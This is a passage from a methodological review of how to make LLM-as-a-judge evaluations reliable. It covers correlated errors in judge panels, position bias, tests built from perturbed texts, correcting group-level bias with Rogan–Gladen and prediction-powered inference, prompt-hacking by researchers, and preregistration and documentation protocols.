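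Repetition can also reduce a systematic error if the researcher varies its cause between runs. Swapping two answers gives each one a turn in the favored position, and Xu and colleagues' reordering of rubric scores works the same way. However, accuracy also depends on how the researcher combines the runs. Soumik ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed. On LLMBar, where one answer is always better, this lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%, because some correct verdicts became ties.

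### Using several judges

Different judges might make different mistakes, in which case a vote could correct them. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20% of texts. If their errors are independent, the chance that a majority is wrong is:

- All three wrong: 0.2³ = 0.8%
- Exactly two wrong: 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%
- Total: 10.4%

If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, taking a majority vote nearly halves the error rate, to about 10%. But if all three always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time.

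Measured errors are often closer to the second case. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* first examines juries made of repeated runs of one model. On LLMBar, the correlation between errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen 3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. A formula in the paper predicted the accuracy of these juries to within 2 percentage points. For the example above, with a correlation of 0.7, the formula gives an error rate of 19.5%, barely better than a single judge.

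With Qwen 3 1.7B, accuracy was 46.3% for one vote, 47.5% for three and 48.2% for five. The gain from one vote to five is only about eight of the 419 pairs and may be chance. Voting is little help to a judge that is wrong more than half the time, so the measured correlations are better evidence than this example. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

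Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers. On the main dataset, MNLI, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli converted the correlation between the judges' errors into an equivalent number of independent votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n is about 2.2. Even with unlimited judges at that correlation, n could not exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

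The table compares the panel's accuracy with that of its best member on four datasets.

| Dataset | Majority of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Comparing the panel with the best single judge is a demanding test, because a researcher needs human labels to know which judge is best. On MNLI, the judges averaged 67.5% accuracy, so the panel beat a randomly chosen judge by about 4.5 points on average. A panel therefore offers some protection against choosing a bad judge, but a researcher with labels may do better by testing the candidates and using the best one.

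Agreement among judges is also weaker evidence than it seems. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if the judges' errors had been independent. Some of these items may have no clear right answer, since Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed.

Choosing models from different developers didn't help much. The average correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the overall average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Rao and Callison-Burch found correlated errors even between LLM judges and decision models, a different kind of automatic grader.

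Combining small language models as judges also adds little accuracy. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that the best of ten three-judge juries was 89.61% accurate, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge. Debate among the judges was no more accurate than the strongest participant alone.

A judge can also share errors with the model it is grading. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used each judge's own answers as the answer key. Judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. Adding more judges that make the same errors would not correct this.

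Several judges are more useful when their errors point in opposite directions, because one judge's high scores can offset another's low ones. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study of sentiment and toxicity, averaging three judges reduced bias by more than a third.

### Using the probabilities of all the scores

A judge usually reports one score, but the model assigns a probability to every possible score. Suppose it gives these probabilities for two answers on a five-point scale:

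| Answer | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Most likely score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 50% | 40% | 4 | 4.3 |
| Second | 40% | 50% | 10% | 4 | 3.7 |

The most likely score is 4 for both answers, so the usual method records a tie. The mean, which weights each score by its probability, favors the first answer.

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that the mean of a judge's score distribution was more accurate than its most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. Having judges score RewardBench answers separately without first writing their reasoning raised accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

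Nearly all of this gain came from breaking ties. When GPT-4o's most likely score was used, 17% of pairs tied, and each tie earned half credit. The mean picked the right answer on 72% of those pairs. This added 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 points of the total 4.0-point gain. Using the mean therefore recovers information that is lost in whole-number scores.

Asking a judge to reason first leaves less of this information to recover. On RewardBench, reasoning reduced the spread of GPT-4o's probabilities by more than half, because the judge had already committed to one line of argument. Judges that scored answers did better without reasoning in 30 of the 40 comparisons that used the mean. But some small models needed reasoning to choose between two answers. Without reasoning, the accuracy of Prometheus 2 7B on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%.

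Using probabilities can also make verdicts more consistent. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) had Llama 3.1 70B score answers on a 100-point scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. Conflicts between these scores and the judge's direct comparisons fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. Part of the drop occurred because equal scores counted as a conflict whenever the direct comparison picked a winner, and averages are rarely equal. For direct comparisons, the researchers added up the probabilities from both answer orders instead of declaring a tie when the orders disagreed. This helped reduce contradictory rankings from 15.2% to 4.4%.

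The mean also limits how much a rewording can affect a borderline text's score, because a slight drop in the probability of "pass" lowers the mean slightly instead of flipping the verdict. But the mean does not remove systematic errors. If stating the author's nationality makes low scores more likely, the mean will fall too.

Some model providers don't reveal these probabilities, but a researcher can still estimate the mean by running the judge several times at a temperature of 1 and averaging the scores. If the judge reasons before scoring, this also averages over several lines of argument instead of relying on one.

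## How can a study test its judge prompt and correct for its errors?

Rerunning a judge shows whether its verdicts are stable, but a stable judge can make the same mistake every time. Norman and colleagues measured both instability and repeated mistakes, using about 541,000 judgments by 21 judges on the benchmarks MT-Bench, RewardBench and JudgeBench. JudgeBench has 350 items labeled for objective correctness.

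Qwen 3 8B, the most repeatable judge, still changed many of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the two answers. On MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash's individual runs matched its majority verdict 99.4% of the time, but its flip rate, the share of verdicts that changed after a swap, was 12.2%. Repeatable verdicts can still depend on answer order because each rerun shows the answers in the same order. A judge that picks the first answer whenever two answers are close will pick it again on every rerun.

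Norman and colleagues also report a position bias score, the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for the first position, but the flip rate is easier to interpret. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192, which is hard to reconcile with its flip rate of 18.9%. If a judge always picks a winner, every pair whose winner stays the same after the swap gives each position one win, so the score cannot exceed half the flip rate, or about 0.095. Ties may account for the excess. A judge that ignores order but calls 20% of pairs ties would choose the first position only 40% of the time, and would score 0.10 if the total included ties.

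Correcting for chance made the biggest difference to weak judges on JudgeBench. GPT-4o agreed with the labels 66.7% of the time, but it would have agreed about half the time by guessing, so its kappa was 0.31. Claude Opus 4.6 had 95.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.88. On MT-Bench, the same two judges had similar results, with 83.2% and 84.8% agreement and kappas of 0.45 and 0.49.

A judge's performance on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its performance on others. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but the second-lowest on JudgeBench, and its flip rate rose from 7.7% on the first to 25.3% on the second. Norman and colleagues recommend rerunning the judge at least three times, swapping the order of the answers, and testing on two different kinds of benchmark. They turned off or limited the models' reasoning, so judges allowed to reason fully may behave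 differently. The best test material for any study that uses a judge is a sample of its own texts, because those are the texts the judge has to score correctly.

### Tests that a useless judge can pass

Researchers can also test a judge by changing its input in a way that has a known effect on the correct verdict. They need more than one such test, because a judge that ignores the text can pass any single one.

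| Test | Right result | A useless judge that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the text so that the right verdict changes | The verdict changes | One that changes its verdict after every edit |
| Edit the text so that the right verdict stays the same | The verdict stays the same | One that gives every text the same verdict |
| Show the same answer in both positions | A tie | One that always declares a tie |

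### Editing the text

The difficult part is making sure each edit has the intended effect. In their study of overclaiming, Chen and colleagues used one family of models to write the edits, another to check them and a third to judge the results. Before the judging, three people read each of 478 sentence pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited, and decided whether the claim had changed. The researchers kept an edit only if most readers confirmed its intended effect. Of the 288 edits meant to make a claim too strong or too broad, 246 passed. Edits that restated a single observation as a general fact passed only 58% of the time.

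Harmless edits were harder to write. When the model had to make a sentence longer without changing its meaning, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. In an early batch of 46 lengthened sentences, most readers thought the claim had changed in 67.4% of cases. Rewriting the instructions three times did not fix this, but using software to reject sentences that contained any of a fixed list of phrases cut the figure to 10.9%. Readers still disagreed about whether added detail changes a claim, so the researchers dropped both kinds of lengthening edit. Without the human check, they would have counted a judge as unstable for correctly responding to a changed claim.

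Results for individual judges show why a test needs both relevant and harmless edits. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict after 56.1% of relevant edits and 8.3% of harmless ones. Llama 4 Scout did so after 9.3% and 2.1%, so it looked more stable but rarely responded to changes in the construct. On average, judges detected 44.5% of strengthened quantifiers, such as "some" becoming "all", but only 21.0% of deleted hedges.

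*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software from RAND that automates much of this work. A model writes variants of each text, another model checks them, and a person can accept, edit or reject them before they go to the judge. The human review can be essential: when the model inserted rule violations into records of AI agents at work, people had to correct 14 of the 16 records.

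The researchers tried the software on four judges. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the expected verdict, averaged over the judges. HarmBench and FORTRESS contain responses to harmful requests, and Persuade contains student essays scored from 1 to 6.

| Variant | HarmBench | FORTRESS | Persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | 68.2% | 83.3% | 37.5% |
| Changed spacing (three versions) | 50.0% to 61.7% | 72.5% to 82.5% | 35.0% to 52.5% |
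| Paraphrase | 71.7% | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Right verdict reversed | 63.3% | 50.0% | Not tested |

The table is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that formatting disrupts judges more than paraphrasing does. On Persuade, exact duplicates did about as badly as texts with changed spacing, so the spacing may have had no effect. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing disrupted the judges more than spacing did. Each test also had only about ten texts.

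The scoring method is part of the problem because a judge that is wrong about the original text will probably also be wrong about a harmless variant, and the score counts this second error as a failure of the variant. To isolate the effect of an edit, researchers should measure how often the judge's verdict changes between the original and edited texts, then subtract how often it changes between reruns on the same text, as JudgeSense does for reworded prompts.

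### Comparing an answer with itself

A judge that can declare a tie should do so when both answers are identical. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, using 102 questions from RewardBench 2. Dark current is the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness. Each judge compared the benchmark's preferred answer with an exact copy and, separately, with a rejected answer of similar length.

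The researchers used two prompts. The neutral one asked for the better answer, or a tie if the two were substantially equal. The strict one allowed a winner only if it had "a material quality advantage". Neither judge in the main study ever preferred one copy to the other under either prompt.

A judge that gets all 102 pairs right could plausibly still have an error rate as high as 2.9%. If it wrongly picks a winner with probability p, and the pairs are independent, it gets all 102 right with probability (1 − p)¹⁰², which equals 5% when p = 2.9%. In a later run on the same questions, gpt-oss-120b picked a winner in 2 of 102 pairs with the neutral prompt, and the upper limit on the error rate was 6.0%.

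The comparisons with a rejected answer show the downside of the strict prompt. Each row covers 204 verdicts. One verdict from Qwen 2.5 with the strict prompt was unreadable, so the counts in that row add up to 203.

| Judge | Prompt | Preferred answer | Tie | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Neutral | 168 | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Strict | 120 | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | Neutral | 178 | 3 | 23 |
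| Qwen 3.6 35B | Strict | 162 | 14 | 28 |

For Qwen 2.5, the strict prompt removed 19 wrong choices but added 66 ties, which is worthwhile only if a wrong choice is at least 3.5 times as bad as a tie. For Qwen 3.6, the strict prompt increased both wrong choices and ties. Both prompts passed the test with identical answers perfectly, so that test could not have revealed these effects.

Comparing identical answers can also miss a strong position preference. In a smaller experiment, Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie in all 40 comparisons of identical, non-blank answers. But when it judged 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, it chose the same position in both orders for 58 of them. A researcher therefore has to test different answers in both orders as well as compare identical ones.

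Llama also picked a winner in all 80 comparisons of blank answers. Pooling these with the 40 ordinary comparisons would give an error rate of 67%, even though the judge made no errors on ordinary text. A judge can also do well on average but poorly on one type of question. In a separate run on 485 questions, one judge with the strict prompt chose the preferred answer 79.7% of the time overall but only 37.7% on questions that tested precise instruction-following.

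### How judge errors can create a difference between groups

Suppose a study uses a judge to compare the share of harmful posts in two dialects, Group A and Group B. Each group has 1,000 posts, of which 20% are truly harmful. The judge catches 90% of the harmful posts in both groups, but it also flags 5% of the harmless posts in Group A and 15% in Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts flagged | 180 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
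| Harmless posts flagged | 40 of 800 | 120 of 800 |
| Harmful share reported | 22% | 30% |

The study would report a gap of 8 percentage points that does not exist, and the judge's overall accuracy of 90% would not reveal the error.

To see where the gap comes from, let θ be the true share of harmful posts, s the share of harmful posts that the judge flags, and f the share of harmless posts that it flags. Medical statisticians call s the sensitivity and 1 − f the specificity. The judge then reports:

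p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Subtracting θ gives the judge's bias in that group:

p − θ = f(1 − θ) − (1 − s)θ

The bias is 2 points in Group A and 10 points in Group B, and the difference between them is the false gap.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) found this kind of distortion in a real evaluation. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, then received different follow-up messages. An automatic scorer flagged answers that made unsupported claims, using fixed rules and, for ambiguous cases, an LLM judge. The scorer's overall F1 was 0.916 in a check of 288 responses, but its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the follow-up. With only 48 responses per follow-up, some of this variation could be chance.

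Crayton therefore checked the comparison itself on 300 matched cases. A follow-up that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 percentage points more unsupported claims than a neutral one according to the scorer, but only 2.3 points more according to the reference labels. The scorer's estimate was 7.0 points higher, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 12.8. Because the reference labels came from another language model, the study shows that two automatic raters disagreed but doesn't prove that the scorer was wrong.

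### Correcting the error in each group

If s and f are known, a researcher can recover the true share by solving the equation for θ:

p = f + (s − f)θ

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, from 2025, recommends this method, which epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen correction. In the example, it gives the right answer for both groups:

- **Group A:** (0.22 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.20
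- **Group B:** (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.20

Now suppose the researcher combines the groups and uses the average false alarm rate, 10%, for both:

- **Group A:** (0.22 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.15
- **Group B:** (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.25

The average of the two estimates is still correct at 20%, but the correction has widened the false gap from 8 points to 10. Subtracting the same number from both groups leaves the gap unchanged, and dividing by 0.80 then enlarges it. A shared error rate works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate in both groups.

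Studies do not always test their judge prompts, but *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. On 164 labeled pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used these rates to correct their results for 65,704 pairs, and acknowledged that the correction assumes constant error rates across all of them.

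The correction divides by s − f, known as Youden's J, so it becomes unreliable when the judge flags harmful and harmless posts at nearly the same rate. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions with Mistral Large as the judge. J was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. Dividing by 0.09 makes any error in the numerator about eleven times as large.

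Fiedler also found a case in which a shared correction reversed the result, confidently ranking the less accurate model first. In simulations with a weak judge, a shared correction could be worse than none. Before using a shared correction, a researcher should estimate J for each group and check whether the values differ. Even if they don't differ significantly, the sample may be too small to detect a real difference.

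Another method, prediction-powered inference, avoids dividing by J. It starts with the human labels and uses the judge to adjust for the difference between the labeled sample and the full collection:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the full collection − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose people flag 18% of a sample, while the judge flags 20% of that sample and 22% of the full collection. With λ = 1, the estimate is 18% + (22% − 20%) = 20%. A refined version, PPI++, sets λ to reduce random error, so a poor judge gets less weight. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ was more dependable than the Rogan–Gladen correction when J was low, but it still needs a separate labeled sample for each group.

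### Estimating judge bias and the research question together

Researchers can also put human and judge scores into one statistical model. At the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, developed this approach for questions such as which of two language models, A or B, gives better answers. For scores from 1 to 10, the basic version is:

φ = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model

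log-odds of a score of j or lower = cⱼ − φ

The variable *grader* is +1 for the judge and −1 for a person, and *model* is +1 for A and −1 for B. A higher φ makes high scores more likely. The statistical model estimates the boundaries between scores, cⱼ, from the data, so a step from 5 to 6 can be larger than one from 9 to 10. The judge's bias is 2β₁, and the difference between the language models is 2β₂. The method is Bayesian and gives a range of plausible values for each.

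In one example with simulated data, two models each answer 50 questions, and a person and a judge score all 100 answers. According to the analysis, the judge is stricter than the person, and model A is the better of the two models. The judge's strictness does not affect the comparison, because it lowers both models' scores equally.

The basic version assumes that the judge is equally strict with both models. To drop that assumption, Dubois and colleagues add a term for each combination of grader and model:

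φ = β₀ + β₁(grader) + β₂ × model + β₃(grader, model)

This version tests whether a judge favors answers from its own model family. A researcher comparing groups of authors can replace *model* with *group* and use a similar equation for yes/no verdicts.

In the dialect example, accurate human labels would show no gap between the groups. The judge's gap in log-odds would be ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.22/0.78), or about 0.42. Without β₃, the analysis fits a single gap to both graders, so the estimate falls between 0 and 0.42. If the judge has labeled many more posts than people have, the estimate will be close to the judge's false gap of 0.42. Adding β₃ lets the analysis estimate a separate gap for each grader, and the human gap is the answer to the research question.

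When the judge's bias can differ freely between groups, its verdicts provide little information about the gap human raters would find between those groups, so the estimate depends mainly on the human labels. The judge saves the most human work when its bias is similar across groups, but the researcher needs human labels to check whether it is.

The approach can also explain why graders disagree. In another simulated example, a standard measure of agreement was below zero but rose substantially after the researchers removed each grader's average strictness, so the graders mostly differed in how high they scored, not in which answers they preferred. All the data in the paper are simulated, so these examples show how to use the method but not how well it works with real judges.

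### What the human-labeled sample must contain

Both approaches need human labels from every group in the comparison. If people label only Group A, researchers cannot tell whether Group B has a higher rate of harm or the judge is stricter with it. When a study compares language models, each model is a group. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends checking the judge separately on each model's answers, partly because judges tended to overrate weaker models from their own family more than any others.

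People and the judge should label the same texts. The judge should use the same prompt and model version as in the main study, and the people should apply the study's definition without seeing the judge's verdicts. Any correction based on the human labels assumes they are correct, so any bias in them will carry over to the corrected result.

Each group's sample also needs enough harmful texts to estimate s and enough harmless ones to estimate f. With 100 harmless posts from Group B, the standard error of f is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 100), or 3.6 percentage points. An error in f changes the corrected share by (1 − θ)/(s − f) times as much, or 1.07 times here. Error in f alone therefore gives Group B's corrected share a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 points, nearly as large as the false gap. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take about 1,400 harmless posts.

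The sample should be random within each group, or the researcher should know how likely each text was to be included. People often label equal numbers of flagged and unflagged texts to find more harmful ones. In Group A, a sample of 100 flagged and 100 unflagged posts would give an s of about 97% instead of 90%, and an f of about 16% instead of 5%. The researcher can correct this by weighting each sampled post by the number of posts it represents. The judge flagged 220 posts and left 780 unflagged, so each flagged post in the sample gets a weight of 2.2 and each unflagged post gets 7.8.

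A sample of difficult cases helps find errors but gives misleading error rates. In Crayton's study, 67% of the scorer's flags after the neutral follow-up were correct in a sample with many difficult cases, compared with 96% in a balanced sample.

When there are too few labels for a precise correction, it may be better to have people label both sides of the comparison directly. Crayton used both methods to measure the effect of a follow-up that insisted the invented subject was real. Direct labeling of 300 matched cases, which took 600 labels, showed an increase of 7.0 points in unsupported claims, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 11.8. The correction used only 96 labels and gave an increase of 3.2 points, but its interval of −14.6 to 19.7 was too wide to show whether the follow-up had any effect.

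## What should a study decide in advance and report?

Researchers need human labels to correct a judge's errors, but many never compare their judge with people. Vaugrante and Hagendorff report that fewer than 8% of language-generation studies that use an LLM judge make this comparison, but they misstate the finding they cite.

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract evaluation methods from conference papers published between 2020 and 2025. Of 3,334 papers on generating text, 679 used a language model as a judge, and 254 of those compared the judge with human judgments. That is 37.4% of the papers that used a judge and 7.6% of all the papers, most of which had no judge to check.

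The true share may be higher than 37.4%. The researchers looked for comparisons only in the 433 papers that had both a judge and a human evaluation, so they may have missed papers that checked a judge against existing human labels. But the figure counts any comparison, however poor the agreement. Of the 179 papers that used both methods without comparing them, 76.3% had people and the judge rate at least one of the same qualities, so they could easily have made a comparison.

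Papers that use a language model as a judge have not become more likely to validate it as the use of judges has spread. In 2025, 46% of the papers used a judge and 16% validated one, so still only about a third of the papers that needed to validate a judge did so.

A study should check its judge against human ratings for each quality it measures and in each language it covers, not only for overall quality. Across 70 manually reviewed papers, judges matched human ratings of overall quality moderately well, but the median correlations for fluency and coherence were around 0.4 or lower. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reports that researchers often validate a judge in a few languages and then use it in others. Of the 33 papers it reviews, only one combined verdicts from several judges.

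### How often a plausible setup gives a false conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how relying on a model's labels can affect a study's conclusions. They took 37 labeling tasks from social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They tested each one with human labels and again with labels from 18 models, using five to seven prompts per task.

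The researchers use "LLM hacking" to mean any case, intentional or not, where the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion. They treated the result from human labels as correct. The table shows how often labels from the best model, one of the smallest models and a random procedure led to a different result.

| Source of labels | False effect | Missed effect | Reversed effect | Overall risk |
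|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The false-effect rate covers hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two columns cover those where they showed one. The overall risk weights the two kinds of hypothesis equally, so it is half the sum of the three error rates.

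These rates probably overstate the danger for a careful study today. The models are old, and the researchers limited their output to 20 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. The method also counts a conclusion as wrong if human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and model labels give 0.04, although the two results are nearly the same. Errors were most common around the 0.05 threshold but also occurred far from it. Accurate labels did not rule them out. On one task, some labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

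A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the model and prompt. At least one combination of the two produced a false effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%.

### What reduced the errors

Human labels gave the best protection against false effects. When Baumann and colleagues analyzed 100 human labels alone, they found false effects about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 38% when they used model labels without correction. But a low rate of false effects is not enough. Random labels had an even lower rate because they rarely produce any significant effect, and a small human sample has some of the same weakness.

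With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk fell to about 20%, lower than with any method that used a model. This comparison favors the human labels because they came from the same set that defined the correct answer, and they could make up as much as 70% of that set.

The researchers also tested statistical corrections that combine a human sample with model labels. The best one brought the rate of false effects down to the expected 5%, but corrections could raise the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using a human-labeled sample to choose the best model for each hypothesis, instead of always using GPT-4o, lowered the overall risk by about 4 points.

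Detailed prompts and worked examples were associated with slightly fewer errors, but together they accounted for less than 1% of the variation that the researchers' analysis could explain. The analysis already controlled for label accuracy, though, and a better prompt would help mainly by making the labels more accurate.

### Trying prompts until a result appears

Researchers can often analyze the same data in several reasonable ways, such as leaving out unusual cases or looking at one subgroup. *P-hacking* means trying these options until one gives a statistically significant result, then reporting only that one. If there is no real effect and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

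*Prompt-Hacking* (2025) describes the same practice with prompts. A researcher who expects a diet program to work might ask a model to judge from food diaries whether people ate less. If the first prompt shows no effect, the researcher can reword it, change the output format or raise the temperature until an effect appears. Each attempt increases the chance of a false result, although the 64% figure doesn't apply directly because the prompts all label the same diaries and their results are not independent.

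This practice changes the data being analyzed, whereas p-hacking normally changes the analysis. A study can do both. The practice is also hard to detect from the published paper, because anyone who reruns the chosen prompt on the same model will probably get a similar result.

Researchers can legitimately revise a prompt to better match human labels, but not because of its effect on the study's conclusion. One safeguard is to develop the prompt on one set of human-labeled texts, measure its accuracy on another, and run the main comparison only once the prompt is final.

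The usual remedy for p-hacking is *preregistration*, publishing a plan before collecting the data. This works less well with a model that is already available, because a researcher can run the study in private and register the plan afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes registering the prompt, settings and analysis, along with a rule for which future models qualify. The researcher then runs the study on the first qualifying model released after registration.

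They tested this with 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings on two tasks where there was no real effect to find. One task was to identify AI-written peer reviews among reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. The other was to say on which of two days a person had eaten fewer calories, where the correct answer should be the later day half the time. When a combination produced a false effect with one model, it failed to do so with the next model in 73.9% of cases on the review task and 72.7% on the calorie task.

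Chance could account for most of the 72.7% in the diet result. The researchers counted a false effect whenever the later day won at least 53 of 100 comparisons, although a significance test would require 59. A model that guessed at random would reach 53 about 31% of the time, and the next such model would fall short 69% of the time.

Waiting for a new model is impractical for some studies, and the new model may share the old one's errors. It is simpler to register several prompts and models and report the results from all of them, as Baumann and colleagues recommend. Researchers could still run the study before registering it, but they would have more trouble finding a false effect that appears in every setup.

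### Two proposals applied to one study

Suppose a company adds a warning message to its chatbot and wants to know whether the warning reduces harmful requests. Researchers collect 1,000 requests from before the change and 1,000 from after. Their draft prompt tells a language model judge to guess the user's age and motive, then label the request harmful or harmless.

LLJ Cards, a documentation framework by Chehbouni and colleagues, has 45 questions on five cards. The table shows problems that researchers might discover by answering the questions.

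| Card | Questions | Subject | Possible problem in this study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 1–9 | The application, the texts and the people affected | Moderation tools are often biased against Black and queer communities, but the researchers have no plan to check for this |
| Evaluation criteria | 10–18 | The definition, its source and what it leaves out | Nobody has decided whether a harmless-sounding question from a burglar counts as harmful |
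| Prototyping | 19–27 | The test set, the prompts tried and the reason for stopping | The researchers tried eight prompts and stopped when the warning seemed to work |
| Pipeline | 28–37 | The model, settings, full prompt and scoring | The prompt includes age and motive, but the definition of harm uses neither |
| Evaluation | 38–45 | Evidence of validity, limitations and possible consequences | People checked the judge only on requests from before the warning |

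The prototyping card is the most relevant to prompt-hacking. Researchers use it to list every model, prompt and setting they tested, with the results if possible, and to record whether they changed the definition after seeing how the judge performed. Chehbouni and colleagues recommend prototyping on a small test set that includes both random and difficult texts.

The cards don't set a standard that a judge must meet. Researchers who tested one prompt only once could say so and still complete the cards. Chehbouni and colleagues drew the cards' questions from earlier literature and do not report testing whether the cards improve studies.

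The variance-aware protocol by Camuffo and colleagues is more specific about what to run. It has three quantities:

- **P** is the number of prompts, all paraphrases of the same question.
- **S** is the number of times each model answers each prompt.
- **M** is the number of models, which should come from different families.

For a single label, the minimum is three prompts, ten samples and one model, or 30 calls per text. The recommended design uses three to five prompts, 20 samples and two models, or 120 to 200 calls per text. For the 2,000 requests, the minimum comes to 60,000 calls and the recommended design to between 240,000 and 400,000. If that is too many, a study could run the full design on a sample of the requests and use the results to decide how much repetition the rest need.

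Here are some invented results for the chatbot study. Each cell gives the share of requests labeled harmful before and after the warning.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% → 9% | 14% → 14% |
| 2 | 13% → 10% | 15% → 14% |
| 3 | 11% → 10% | 14% → 13% |

With model A, the drop is statistically significant at the 5% level for prompts 1 and 2. The other three drops are not significant, and model B shows no change with prompt 1. Researchers who used only model A and prompt 1 would have reported that the warning cut harmful requests by a quarter. The full table shows that this conclusion depends on the model and the prompt's wording.

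The protocol also requires the researchers to decide in advance how to combine the labels. For each model, they take the majority label across the samples for each prompt, then the majority across prompts. They then combine the models' labels. How they group the votes can change the result. Suppose a model labels a request harmful in 11 of 20 samples with prompt 1, 11 of 20 with prompt 2 and 3 of 20 with prompt 3. The request counts as harmful because two of the three prompts have a "harmful" majority. But only 25 of the 60 samples were labeled harmful, so a single vote over all the samples would label the request harmless. The researchers also need a rule for ties, since two models can disagree and 20 samples can split evenly.

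If agreement between models is low (kappa below 0.6), Camuffo and colleagues recommend a statistical method that estimates each model's reliability and weights its labels accordingly. If kappa between prompts or models falls below 0.4, the researchers should revise the design or have people review the texts.

Another safeguard is an *audit set*, a fixed group of texts with known labels that the researchers run through the model again whenever it changes. This could matter a great deal here, because if the researchers label the older requests first and the provider then updates the model, the update's effect on the labels could be mistaken for an effect of the warning. Labeling the requests in random order would also help.

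Repetition would not reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose the warning leads some users to disguise harmful requests as research, and both models classify those requests as genuine research. Their results would agree but show a drop in harmful requests that never happened. Only human labels from both before and after the warning could reveal the error.

Camuffo and colleagues recommend having experts label 5% to 10% of the texts when a study uses the labels to test a hypothesis. Here, that is at most 200 requests. If 12% are harmful, the sample would contain only about 12 harmful requests from each period. If the judge catches 80% of harmful requests, the estimate of that rate would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points in each period, which is far too imprecise to help explain a drop of 3 points. The researchers should therefore choose the sample size based on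 the precision they need rather than a fixed percentage.

### Where the recommendations conflict

Camuffo and colleagues recommend asking one question per prompt, while Pipal and colleagues favor combining questions to save money. The choice depends on how the study will use the answers. In the chatbot study, the main result depends on the harm label, so that label should have its own call. If the researchers also want to count the topics and languages of the requests, they can get both labels in a second call.

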